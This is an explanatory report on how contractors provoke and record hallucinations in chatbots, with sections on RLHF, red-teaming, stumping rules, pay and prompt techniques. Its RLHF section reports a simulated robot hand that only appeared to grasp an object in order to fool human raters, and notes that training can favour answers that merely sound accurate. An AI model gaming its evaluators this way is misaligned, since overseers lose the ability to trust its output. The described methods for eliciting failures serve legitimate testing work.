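# How human contractors induce hallucinations in language models, and what their data does

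## What the work is and the terms it uses

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state falsehoods as if they were facts. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. The companies that build the models pay people to deliberately cause hallucinations, and use the results to train and test later models. Many of these people are contractors who work through an outside firm or an online platform. They write prompts for a model or check, rate and rewrite its answers.

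A task can be as small as one question about a little-known person. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots in May 2025 for the title of the dissertation by Adam Kalai, the paper's first author and a computer scientist at OpenAI. The DeepSeek app answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005. The real dissertation has a different title and dates from 2001. ChatGPT and Llama, a model from Meta, each gave another wrong title and year. None of the three searched the web.

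A contractor who drew such a reply out of a model would look up the dissertation, mark the answer false and note the correct one. On its page *What it takes to catch AI when it's confidently wrong*, Outlier, a platform that pays people to test models, describes the basic form of the job as a pass-or-fail judgment. On other projects the model gives two answers at a time. For *AI Is a Lot of Work*, Dzieza (2023) interviewed a woman in Texas who spent her days talking to Sparrow, a chatbot from Google DeepMind. She picked the better answer in each pair and wrote down why. Sometimes, when both were bad, her instructions encouraged her to write a better one, and about half the time she did.

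### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the source the model had to use. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which leaves out true statements that the source doesn't support.

The invented dissertation is an error about the world, so a contractor needs evidence from outside the conversation to catch it. The other kind of hallucination arises when a user gives the model a document. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the regulator rejected it. A contractor needs only the article to catch this error. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic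 Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness, which means consistency with a given source, from factuality, which means agreement with the real world. A true claim can therefore still be a hallucination of this second kind, as it would be if the summary correctly named the vaccine's manufacturer but the article never mentioned it.

Researchers also use a competing pair of terms that doesn't exactly match this one. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, calls a statement intrinsic if it conflicts with the text given to the model and extrinsic if it conflicts with the model's training data. By that definition, a model that repeats a common myth from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating, and so is a model whose answer was right until the world changed. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*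 (2026) points out that the choice of definition shapes what a test measures, so it matters to anyone reading a score. Contractors can rarely see the training data, so in practice they judge answers against the facts or the document.

An abstention is a reply in which the model says it does not know or declines to answer. It is not a hallucination, though it may be no more useful to the person asking. Developers have to accept more of one to reduce the other. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compared Claude Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. The newer model abstained less and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower.

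One reply can also abstain and hallucinate at once, so a contractor who stops reading at the disclaimer can miss a false claim that follows. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a test built from more than 60,000 invented terms and events. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had abstained and found false claims about related matters in 11 of them. For example, when asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" took place, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered that no such event seemed to be well documented, but then described a derailment near Atlanta's airport that had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

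In a reasoning mistake, the model has the information it needs but goes wrong in working out the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered two or three, when the correct answer is one. They classify this miscount as an intrinsic hallucination. Popular usage is even looser, and the software developer Simon Willison has complained that people apply "hallucination" to any mistake a model makes. Distinguishing reasoning mistakes from invented facts is useful because they have different remedies. A model that miscounts needs better training in counting, whereas a model that invents a dissertation needs either the missing fact or training to abstain.

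### How human judgments change a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known way to use contractors' judgments to change a language model. Contractors compare two answers to the same prompt and record which is better. The two answers and that record make up a preference pair. Engineers use these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They use a reward model because training requires far more judgments than people could supply by hand.

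No step in this process involves looking up a fact. Dzieza recounts an early experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind in which people's feedback was supposed to teach a simulated robot hand to grab an object. Instead, the hand hovered between the object and the viewer, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Text has the same weakness. If contractors mark an answer as accurate because it sounds accurate, training will favour answers that sound accurate. The value of a preference pair about a factual question therefore depends largely on how well the answers were checked.

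### Looking for falsehoods on purpose

Red-teaming means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail. In this report, the failure is hallucination. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), the US military coined the term for exercises in which part of its own forces played the enemy, and the colour refers to the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists adopted the term for staged break-ins. In AI, red-teaming now includes provoking a model into "undesired or incorrect responses".

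Spotting an incorrect response, unlike an undesired one, takes someone who already knows the facts or checks them. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a September 2022 memo, describes a study in which participants tried to get models to give offensive or otherwise harmful replies, and rated how well their own attacks had worked. That arrangement makes sense for a racist joke, because anyone who reads the reply can see what it is. But someone who asks about an obscure chemist and gets three fluent paragraphs back cannot tell from the text alone whether the attack has worked.

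Google's launch material for its chatbot Bard contained a hallucination that nobody had caught beforehand. Bard had generated the false statement that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system.

A contractor checking an answer can also mistake one kind of error for another. Futurism's *Down the AI-sle* describes how ChatGPT declined to name a spouse for Joe Wilkins, a contributor to the site, and then produced what the article calls a fake biography of a professor with two children who had published a memoir and several books of poems. An American poet named Joe Wilkins does teach at a university and has published a memoir, so ChatGPT had probably described the wrong man. The answer was still false about the Futurism contributor, but a contractor would have to search a little further to know whether to report an invented biography or a confusion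 between two people with the same name.

Gillespie and colleagues ask whose values decide what counts as harmful content, a question that can't be settled by looking things up. A question of fact usually has an answer somewhere, but finding it takes time.

### What becomes of a failure, and why ordinary prompts supply too few

According to the 2022 memo, developers can use what red-teamers find to train a model or to identify its weaknesses. For training, they can pair the hallucinated answer with a corrected one, or with an honest abstention, and use the pair in RLHF. To identify weaknesses, they keep the prompt with an answer key, which is the answer recorded as correct, and put the same question to later models. An item used for training is no longer a reliable test, because a correct answer may show only that the model has memorised it.

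Contractors also test models live. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the model's testing, describes how crowdworkers chatted with several Claude models and tried to elicit false or inaccurate statements. Raters then judged which of two models gave the more honest response, with the older Claude Opus 4.5 as the baseline. A win rate above 50% meant that raters found a model more honest than Opus 4.5. The win rate does not measure how many falsehoods either model produced.

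Developers look for failures in everyday use. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. But this kind of reading finds fewer failures as models get better. If a model hallucinated in one out of a hundred ordinary replies, people would have to check a hundred thousand replies to collect a thousand failures. At one in a thousand, they would have to check a million.

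Ordinary questions also tend to be about things that the training text mentions often, and models answer these well. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. After the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, its hallucination rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of all the birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to say it does not know, so the limit does not apply directly to a finished chatbot, but it suggests that rarely mentioned facts are a good place to look for hallucinations.

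An obscure real name can be better at inducing hallucinations than an invented one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. It found that the model declined to answer by default, and that recognising a name switched this default off. The model declined when asked about "Michael Batkin", a name it did not recognise. When it recognised a name but had no other information about the person, the default could still switch off, and the model made something up.

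The wording of a question also affects how often a model hallucinates. When Jung and Gonen asked Gemini 3.6 Flash, a 2026 Google model, whether an invented term existed, it failed to abstain about 6% of the time. When they asked what the term meant, it failed to abstain about 42% of the time. They acknowledge that web search often helps chatbots avoid this. Other current models do much better on similar questions. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both scored above 96% on Anthropic's own test with made-up concepts and non-existent research, and the company called the test effectively saturated. These scores are not comparable with Jung and Gonen's figures, because Anthropic's test looks for models that reject a premise when asked directly but play along when the user assumes it. Still, a test that good models nearly always pass provides hardly any failures to learn from.

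Contractors make up for the shortage by targeting models' weak spots. Adversarial data are examples that someone wrote, or kept, because a model failed on them. Writers usually produce them with a model in the loop, which means they see a live model's answer to each attempt and can change the wording or the subject before trying again. Surge AI, a firm that sells data work to AI developers, describes such a set-up from a project with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its workers wrote stories meant to slip past a program that detects violence, and the screen showed them in real time how violent the program rated each story. Finding hallucinations is harder, because the screen shows the model's answer but not whether it is true.

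The search is slow even with instant scores. In Surge's account, the writer often needed hours to find a single example. Developers can track the difficulty with the fooling rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a confirmed model failure. A high fooling rate doesn't mean that ordinary users encounter falsehoods that often, because the people writing the prompts were trying to cause them.

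### Where the practice came from

Crowd work on data is older than chatbots. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began planning ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, in 2007. Thousands of people labelled existing pictures for it on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In the late 2010s, researchers began asking crowd workers to write new inputs that language systems would get wrong.

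AI developers soon adopted the method. Gillespie and colleagues report that Anthropic recruited several hundred crowdworkers without special training for its 2022 study and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The company published about 40,000 of the resulting attacks. Surge AI was already offering such teams for hire, and requests for its work jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Dzieza reported that by mid-2023 Surge AI's customers included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Gillespie and colleagues write that companies more widely have shifted red-teaming from their own employees to outside vendors, often overseas.

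Volunteers also did some of this work. At the hacking conference DEF CON in August 2023, more than 2,000 people tried to make leading chatbots misbehave. A reporter whose account appeared on Michigan Public (2023) asked for false history and got it from two chatbots. One produced a news report on a Great Depression in 1992, and the other described a meeting between Abraham Lincoln and George Washington at Mount Vernon. Neither response indicated that the story was fiction. The reporter could not get the chatbots to defame Taylor Swift.

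Paid work has kept growing since then. Cox (September 2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that thousands of contractors were helping to improve OpenAI's models. That count covers every kind of task, not just searching for falsehoods.

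## How a task is set, done and paid

A developer usually hires a data firm, which recruits the contractors. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the firms that supply developers such as OpenAI and Meta include Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1.

*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) described a longer chain of contractors behind Google's chatbot Gemini. Google contracted with GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that employed about 1,400 people in the United States to rate and correct answers. GlobalLogic also took on subcontractors through staffing agencies. After the agencies took their cut, the subcontractors earned about two-thirds of what their colleagues did. An organiser at the Alphabet Workers Union estimated that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten firms like GlobalLogic.

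Google told Fraizer that Hitachi employed the raters and was responsible for their working conditions. The law on this point was unsettled at the time. In January 2025 the US labour board ruled that Google was the joint employer of a different group of contractors, but a court nullified the decision in April.

Contractors often don't know whom they are working for, so their distance from the developer affects the work as well as the pay. Outlier, which belongs to the data firm Scale AI, gives its projects code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, one of its contractors says that Outlier strictly forbade them to discuss who the client might be. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* describes a GlobalLogic rater who knew the client was Google but had no idea how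 Google used the work. Contractors in this position have to follow the instructions as written, because they cannot ask an engineer what a puzzling rule is for.

### From the instructions to the review

A task can start from a prompt that a real user wrote, as in OpenAI's Project Lily, or from one that the contractor invents to try to make the model fail. Data firms often call the second kind of work "stumping" the model.

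Handshake AI's *Project Proctor Fellow Onboarding Playbook*, from March 2026, describes a stumping project in unusual detail. Handshake AI recruits specialists to write problems for AI models. The online copy is on a personal website, so its origin is less certain than if the company had published it. Project Proctor's contractors looked for reasoning mistakes in science problems, not for hallucinations. The steps are still a useful guide, because a contractor looking for hallucinations also has to write a prompt, get a wrong answer and prove that it is wrong.

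The work begins with instructions, which sometimes direct contractors to a known weakness in the model. Scale AI kept project files in online documents that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, these included at least seven confidential manuals for Google, which described problems with Bard, such as difficulty with complex questions, and told contractors how to address them.

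Project Lily has its own guides, and Cox saw one that defined an excellent response as understanding the user's intent, giving "helpful and accurate assistance" and being clear, natural and suitably warm. Other project documents were about making ChatGPT less flattering and less likely to talk as if it were human. These contractors look for several qualities besides accuracy, so an answer with a small factual error could still do well on the others.

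On Project Lily, contractors pick a task from a dashboard, and the topic is whatever the user asked about. Contractors on Project Proctor chose a topic from chemistry, biology, engineering, physics and astronomy, and had to stay within their own expertise.

The prompt on Project Lily may be a whole conversation, and a summary of the user's earlier requests to ChatGPT sometimes appears above it. OpenAI says it first runs conversations through a program that removes personal information, but acknowledges that some details get through. The contractor reads the prompt and summarises what the user seems to want. On Project Proctor, the contractor instead wrote an original problem, usually at graduate level, with exactly one answer that others could verify.

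Some projects call for prompts that fall between an everyday question and a hard science problem. The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025) is a first-person account by a contractor for a large, unnamed data firm. On the writer's first project, contractors searched the internet for public-domain images and wrote prompts that a chatbot could answer only by interpreting the images. For example, a contractor might find a royal family tree and ask how certain members were related. The contractor could then check the tree to see whether the chatbot had named a relationship it didn't show.

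When the prompt is ready, the contractor gets live answers. On Project Proctor, a contractor received two answers from one model. If both were right, the contractor had to change the prompt and try again. When at least one was wrong, the contractor requested two answers from another model, which also had to get at least one wrong. Contractors on Project Lily receive a set of ChatGPT's answers to the user's prompt and judge them without trying to make them worse.

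The next step is checking the facts, where the documented practices vary most. Project Proctor's contractors had to confirm that each failure was genuine, which they could do by comparing the answer with their own worked solution. A contractor who asks about a little-known person has no worked solution to compare with. Project Lily's contractors work in three stages: they read the prompt, summarise the request, and rate and critique the answers. They must judge whether the answers are accurate, but looking things up is not a separate stage. Bard's raters had to do even less checking in 2023, when their guidelines did not require a "rigorous fact check", according to Android Central's *Google Bard's human trainers claim they are frustrated with 'convoluted' tasks*.

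Contractors usually rate answers against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Nieman Lab interviewed Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California who found work with Outlier in 2024. In most of her tasks, she read real, anonymised conversations with products such as ChatGPT and Meta AI and rated the model's replies against a rubric. The contractor who wrote for The Spinoff had to study long documents about rating answers for accuracy, writing style, safety and how well they followed instructions.

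Contractors often have to justify a rating in writing. On Project Proctor, the contractor wrote one critique for each model, identifying the step where the reasoning went wrong and explaining why. According to the playbook, a more detailed critique was more likely to be approved. Contractors on Project Lily also write critiques, but Cox doesn't describe what these must contain.

Some contractors then write the answer the model should have given. The Spinoff's contractor wrote an ideal reply to every prompt. Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher whom Fraizer interviewed, often rewrote answers at GlobalLogic as well as grading them. Project Proctor required a complete solution, three hints and a seven-point rubric that others could use to mark future attempts.

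Finally, another person reviews the work. At the firm where The Spinoff's contractor worked, reviewers and auditors checked every task before it went to the client. On Project Proctor, a reviewer approved each task or returned it with feedback, and scored its quality from one to five. The company limited how much work contractors could do until their scores averaged at least three. Automated checks also looked for plagiarism and ambiguous wording. According to the playbook, these checks could be wrong, and contractors could resubmit without making the suggested changes.

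### What happens when only failures count

Many stumping projects accept a prompt only if a model fails on it. Turing's *Building 1,000+ Model-Breaking Coding Evaluation Tasks With Reference-Free Rubrics* describes a coding project in which a leading model's response had to fail at least one highly critical item on the rubric. Quality managers then recorded why it failed. Outlier's *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance* advertised for people to write questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of advanced knowledge and reasoning. The questions had to be valid, and neither AI models nor average humans should be able to answer them.

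Project Proctor's rule was stricter than Turing's in that it required failures from two models. But a question could satisfy this rule even if both models usually answered it correctly. Suppose each model gets a question right four times out of five, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance that a model gets at least one of two answers wrong is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The chance that both models do so is 0.36², or about 13%. If the contractor tries ten equally difficult versions of the question, the chance that at least one qualifies rises to about 75%. The contractor may believe that the final wording exposed a weakness when the failures were due to chance.

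Project Proctor also required at least one correct answer. If all four answers were wrong, the software ran the question again, and at least one of the further attempts had to succeed. The playbook's stated reason was to make the work "immediately valuable for training". A model that learns by trial and error has no successful attempt to learn from if it never solves the problem.

Requiring at least one model to reach the recorded answer also offers some protection against a bad answer key. If a contractor records the wrong answer as correct, every model that gets the question right appears to have failed. Under a rule that rewards only failures, a contractor could profit from this mistake or even make it on purpose. The requirement would expose many such cases, but not those where a model makes the same error as the contractor and is marked correct. Careful reviewers can miss such errors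 too.

A contractor can also earn approval with a contrived prompt. In *What does it mean to "break" the model?*, the data firm Mindrift quotes a trainer who says that questions from ordinary professional life "either run out quickly or turn out not to be suitable for training AI", often because they are not at the right level of difficulty. Mindrift recommends that contractors create a task, observe where the model succeeds or fails, and improve the task step by step. This can produce a better problem, but it can also make the problem less like anything a user would ask.

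Project Proctor's playbook banned trick wording, questions that depended on obscure, rarely cited papers, and yes-or-no questions, whose answers a model can guess. A mistake in rounding or simple arithmetic did not count as a failure. These rules suit a project about reasoning, but a project about hallucinations would lose many of its most productive questions if it banned obscure facts.

Contractors can also earn approvals by reusing a trick that works. Once a contractor discovers that a model tends to confuse two people with the same name, finding more such pairs is quicker than looking for a different weakness. A developer could then receive a thousand failures that illustrate the same problem. Project Proctor told contractors not to exploit any one weakness more than once a week, and banned prompts built from a template.

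Each week the three contractors with the most approved tasks earned a $600 bonus, and the next three earned $250. Top performers had five to ten approvals a week, so the $600 bonus added $60 a task for someone with ten. Because payment required a reviewer's approval as well as a model's failure, contractors had a reason to follow the rules. They also had a reason to produce tasks quickly and to argue that doubtful failures were real.

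The rubric created a similar temptation. Project Proctor's contractors were supposed to write a rubric that gave their own solution full marks and the models' answers no more than three points out of seven. A contractor could meet that target by giving the most weight to whatever the models had left out, even if it mattered little.

Temptations like these grow as failures become harder to find. In *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, The Information quoted a linguistics expert who could write three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't do. With GPT-5, released in 2025, the expert managed only one or two.

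### Pay and unpaid hours

Contractors' hourly rates range from about the minimum wage to several hundred dollars, with the highest rates going to people with professional qualifications. Many of the published figures come from job advertisements. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported on recruiters seeking attorneys. The job board AITraining.jobs calculated a median from 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. The table lists these figures beside the rates that contractors reported receiving.

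| Date | Work | US dollars per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| From spring 2024 | Rating real conversations for Outlier, one US contractor | Mostly 17 to 20 | Nieman Lab |
| Early 2024 to September 2025 | Writing prompts and ideal answers for an unnamed firm, among other projects | 40 at first, later 25 | The Spinoff |
| From December 2024 | Writing prompts and rating answers for Outlier, one UK contractor | 15 | AlgorithmWatch |
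| May 2025 | Rating for Google at GlobalLogic | From 16, or 20 and above for "super raters" | Fraizer |
| September 2025 | Rating for Google at GlobalLogic | 16 to 21 | Tangermann |
| 2025 | Writing questions for Humanity's Last Exam | 20 to 50, advertised | Outlier |
| October 2026 | Specialist work for AI developers | 150 and above at the top end | Bianet |
| October 2026 | Legal work for AI developers | 400, advertised | PYMNTS |
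| 5 December 2026 | AI training jobs of all kinds | 50, median of advertised rates | AITraining.jobs |

GlobalLogic's super raters did the same kind of work as its generalist raters, but they usually had a master's degree or a doctorate. The $15 or $20 in older reports is mostly what particular people earned for general work, while the median of $50 in December 2026 is based on offers that include jobs for doctors, lawyers and engineers. The difference therefore does not mean that pay has more than doubled.

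Unpaid hours also reduce what contractors earn per hour. AlgorithmWatch interviewed John, a man in Brighton who joined Outlier shortly before starting a PhD in literature. Over three months he spent about 36 hours on paid work and 12 hours on unpaid training. His $15 an hour therefore came to $11.25 at most, which was below the UK minimum wage. Other Outlier contractors estimated their hourly earnings, counting all their unpaid time. One in Portugal estimated about $4, one in the United States less than $5 and one in Germany $7.

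When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier about accusations of wage theft, the company replied but would not answer the specific questions. Some of the accusations have reached the courts. In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a former contractor, sued Scale AI in San Francisco, alleging that the company had promised $25 an hour and paid only part of it.

Contractors also lose time waiting for work. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. The union was campaigning for these workers, and 160 people cannot represent the whole workforce, but the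 results are consistent with what individual contractors told AlgorithmWatch.

Contractors hired at a high rate may still get no work. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre has summarised a Business Insider report on contractors whom Uber recruits to train Google's AI. One took a job at $150 an hour but never got any hours, and later learned by email that the project had ended. Another lost the job by email after about a week, with no reason given.

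### Time limits and unfamiliar subjects

Many contractors have a time limit for each task. In July 2023, Google's contractors had as little as three minutes to audit some of Bard's answers, according to internal documents that Fortune (2023) described. Six contractors said their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex as Google competed with OpenAI. They had to assess answers about medication doses and state laws without expertise in either subject.

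Later projects allowed more time, but contractors could lose pay if they exceeded it. The contractor who wrote for The Spinoff initially had up to three hours for a task with several linked prompts, including the time to find a suitable image. Some people began looking for images before they started the timer, without pay. Anyone who ran out of time could lose hours of work and receive nothing for it, sometimes because of a fault in the platform. The firm later shortened the time paid at the full rate and added extra time at a much lower rate, eventually about $14 an hour. A manager told the writer that the work was high quality but too slow.

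AlgorithmWatch found similar rules at Outlier. Contractors who needed more time could abandon a task or continue at a reduced rate, and on some projects they received nothing if they hadn't finished when the extra time ran out. A US teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document, and near the end the software flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but could not identify the other before the timer stopped, and faced losing payment for the whole task.

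Under these rules, careful fact-checking costs the contractor money. A contractor might have 30 minutes to judge a biography and spend 25 of them confirming dates. If the last claim requires a search through university records, the contractor can accept it without checking, mark it false without proof or carry on for less money. A developer who sees only the final rating cannot tell which the contractor chose. In the union's survey, more than half of the workers who received an estimated time for each task said the estimate was often too short to do the work accurately.

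Lack of expertise makes the problem worse. In the same survey, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Tangermann's summary of a September 2025 Guardian investigation reported that GlobalLogic's raters had to verify answers about architecture, astrophysics and medicine without being specialists. One rater, under pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, pictured someone who had just been diagnosed searching for what she was editing. A rater without medical training can check whether an answer matches a reputable website, but may not notice that the website describes a different stage of the disease.

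Google disputed that such ratings shape its models. In a statement that Tangermann quoted, a spokesperson said that quality raters give outside feedback on Google's products, and that their ratings show the company how its systems are performing but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a wrong rating could mislead Google about how often Gemini makes mistakes without teaching Gemini to repeat one. The ratings could still affect the models indirectly, since engineers may use them to decide what to change. The statement also seems hard to reconcile with Levario's work at GlobalLogic, which included drafting detailed instructions that helped to train Google's products. But it was about quality raters, and may not have covered everything that GlobalLogic's employees did.

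### Contractors who use AI, and one who chose the worst answers

A contractor short of time can ask a chatbot to do the work. In September 2026 Cox reported that firms working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for this. One contractor said the firms had caught "tons" of people among thousands. Another admitted using AI, saying they had felt no joy in the job and "just needed a little boost". This person shared what appeared to be a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

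Using a chatbot can defeat the purpose of a hallucination task. If a contractor asks a chatbot whether another model's false claim is true, the chatbot may repeat the falsehood, particularly if both models learned from similar text. The developer then has a record that a human agreed with the claim, although no human checked it.

Other contractors are responsible for catching those who use AI. Their guide, which Cox obtained, banned them from using AI detection software because it was unreliable, and from using AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. They had to judge the overall pattern of a person's work and not explain their suspicions, since that would help people hide their AI use. Signs included repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and unusually fast work. These also occur in honest work, so some suspicions are likely to be wrong.

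Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox spoke to, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. The company said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

Cox also interviewed a contractor who had trained models for various AI companies and sometimes chose the worst answers to sabotage the training. At other times, the contractor chose at random. When there are two answers, a random choice is still right about half the time. If one in ten contractors chose at random and everyone else judged perfectly, about 5% of the recorded preferences would be wrong, compared with 10% if that tenth always chose the worse answer.

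The contractor was unsure whether the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating. When many people rate the same answers, a developer can compare their judgments and give less weight to someone who regularly disagrees with the rest. This is harder when one contractor writes the prompt, records the correct answer and explains the model's mistake, because the reviewer may be the only other person who checks whether the model was wrong.

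## How people get a model to make things up

A contractor can make a model hallucinate by asking about something that appeared rarely or never in its training data, or by wording the question so that an invented answer fits it better than an honest one. Many good prompts do both. Much of the evidence on these techniques comes from tests without web search, so it shows what models do from memory. Search prevents some of these failures but not all.

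### Obscure people and places

A typical prompt about an obscure place is "When did the railway station at Dingwall, in the Scottish Highlands, open, and who designed it?" The contractor can check the answer in local histories, but it appears on few other pages. A model's training data includes enough about Victorian stations for it to produce a plausible year and architect, even if it hasn't learned the real ones.

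Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, found more evidence that questions about obscure real things induce more hallucinations than questions about invented ones. They asked models about artworks by little-known artists in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations, then used the same question templates for invented artworks and papers. The models tended to make up answers about the real items and abstain on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real item leaves some trace in the training text, so a guess has some chance of being right. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often when it reasoned before answering, but DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

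This appears to contradict Jung and Gonen, who propose invented terms as a stand-in for rare ones, but both findings could be true. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject, they found a correlation of 0.78 between abstention rates for invented and rare terms, against only 0.31 for invented and common terms. A correlation shows that two rates rise and fall together, but the rates can still differ in size. For example, a model could abstain on 90% of invented terms and 60% of rare ones.

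### Why rare facts are a good target

A result from Kalai and colleagues gives a mathematical reason to ask about rare facts. They derived a lower limit on a model's errors from the share of facts seen only once in training. The limit applies to a base model, which has finished the first stage of training but has not yet learned to behave as a chatbot. Their main example is birthdays, because nothing else about a person reveals the date.

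Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday. Of these, 800 concern 100 famous people, who each appear eight times, and the other 200 concern 200 people who each appear once. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear once divided by the number of statements. Here it is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%.

Alan Turing devised a method that uses the singleton rate to estimate what the text left out. If a fifth of the birthday statements are about people who appear only once, roughly a fifth of further statements from the same source should be about people who have not yet appeared.

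If we ask the model 1,000 birthday questions, with the same mix of famous and obscure people as in its training text, about 800 will concern people whose birthdays appeared in that text. A model with perfect memory gets all of these right. For the other 200 or so, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that answers every question gets about 199 of them wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but a base model learns to imitate its training text, and text that mentions a birthday normally gives the date.

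The wrong answers in this example are therefore about people the text never mentions. The 200 people it mentions once are used only to estimate how often questions about unmentioned people will come up.

The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Roughly, it is the gap between how often the model gives the answers it rates as likely and how often those answers occur in the training text.

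With 1,000 statements, the term containing N is about 2.4, or 240%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The small example only shows where the proportion comes from. With a hundred million statements and the same singleton rate of 20%, that term shrinks to about 1.5 percentage points, and 2/364 is about half a point. The model must then get at least about 18% of the answers wrong, minus δ.

The proof assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer and one way to write it, that the training text contains no errors, and that the questions are drawn from the same distribution as the text. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text, or several ways of stating a fact, to raise the error rate. They argue that ordinary first-stage training keeps δ small.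 Later training may fail to remove many of these errors, because most tests give no credit for abstaining.

A contractor cannot count how often a name appears in a company's private training text. Jung and Gonen counted mentions in a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and the number of search results for a name gives a cruder estimate.

### Near-identical names

"In which journal did Ian Goodfellow publish 'Generative adversarial networks', and on which pages?" is a hard question because two of his papers have nearly the same title. Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in the proceedings of a conference in 2014, and "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. When Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on the subject, the model made up a 2023 article called "Generative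 Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". The real 2020 paper has more than 19,000 citations, so rare exposure to it does not explain the error.

Shared names cause trouble because models learn from text, which doesn't give each person or thing a fixed identifier. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) made this point in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, for which they extracted a database of facts from GPT-5.1. In the database, about 132,000 people, places and other things shared some 41,000 names. More than 300 entries were called "Faculty of Law", each at a different university. The researchers put a short description beside each name in the prompt so that the model could distinguish Munich the city from *Munich* the 2005 film.

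A contractor should also specify which person a question is about. If a question about "Joe Wilkins" does not say which one, the model may correctly describe a different Joe Wilkins, partly because the question is ambiguous. The error is more clearly the model's when the prompt identifies one person and the model still describes another.

Web search does not prevent this kind of error and can cause it. The Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported that a Google AI summary had falsely said the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had convictions for sexual assault and other offences. A First Nation north of Halifax confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert. MacIsaac later learned that the material came from articles about another man with the same last name. Google and the First Nation apologised. MacIsaac has since sued Google, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over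 AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

### Exact dates, figures and quotations

A contractor can also take a subject that the model can answer questions about and ask for a detail that few texts repeat. One such prompt is "Quote the first sentence of chapter 12 of Anthony Trollope's *Castle Richmond*." Many pages summarise Trollope's novels, but far fewer reproduce that sentence. The book is out of copyright, so the contractor can check the answer in a free online copy.

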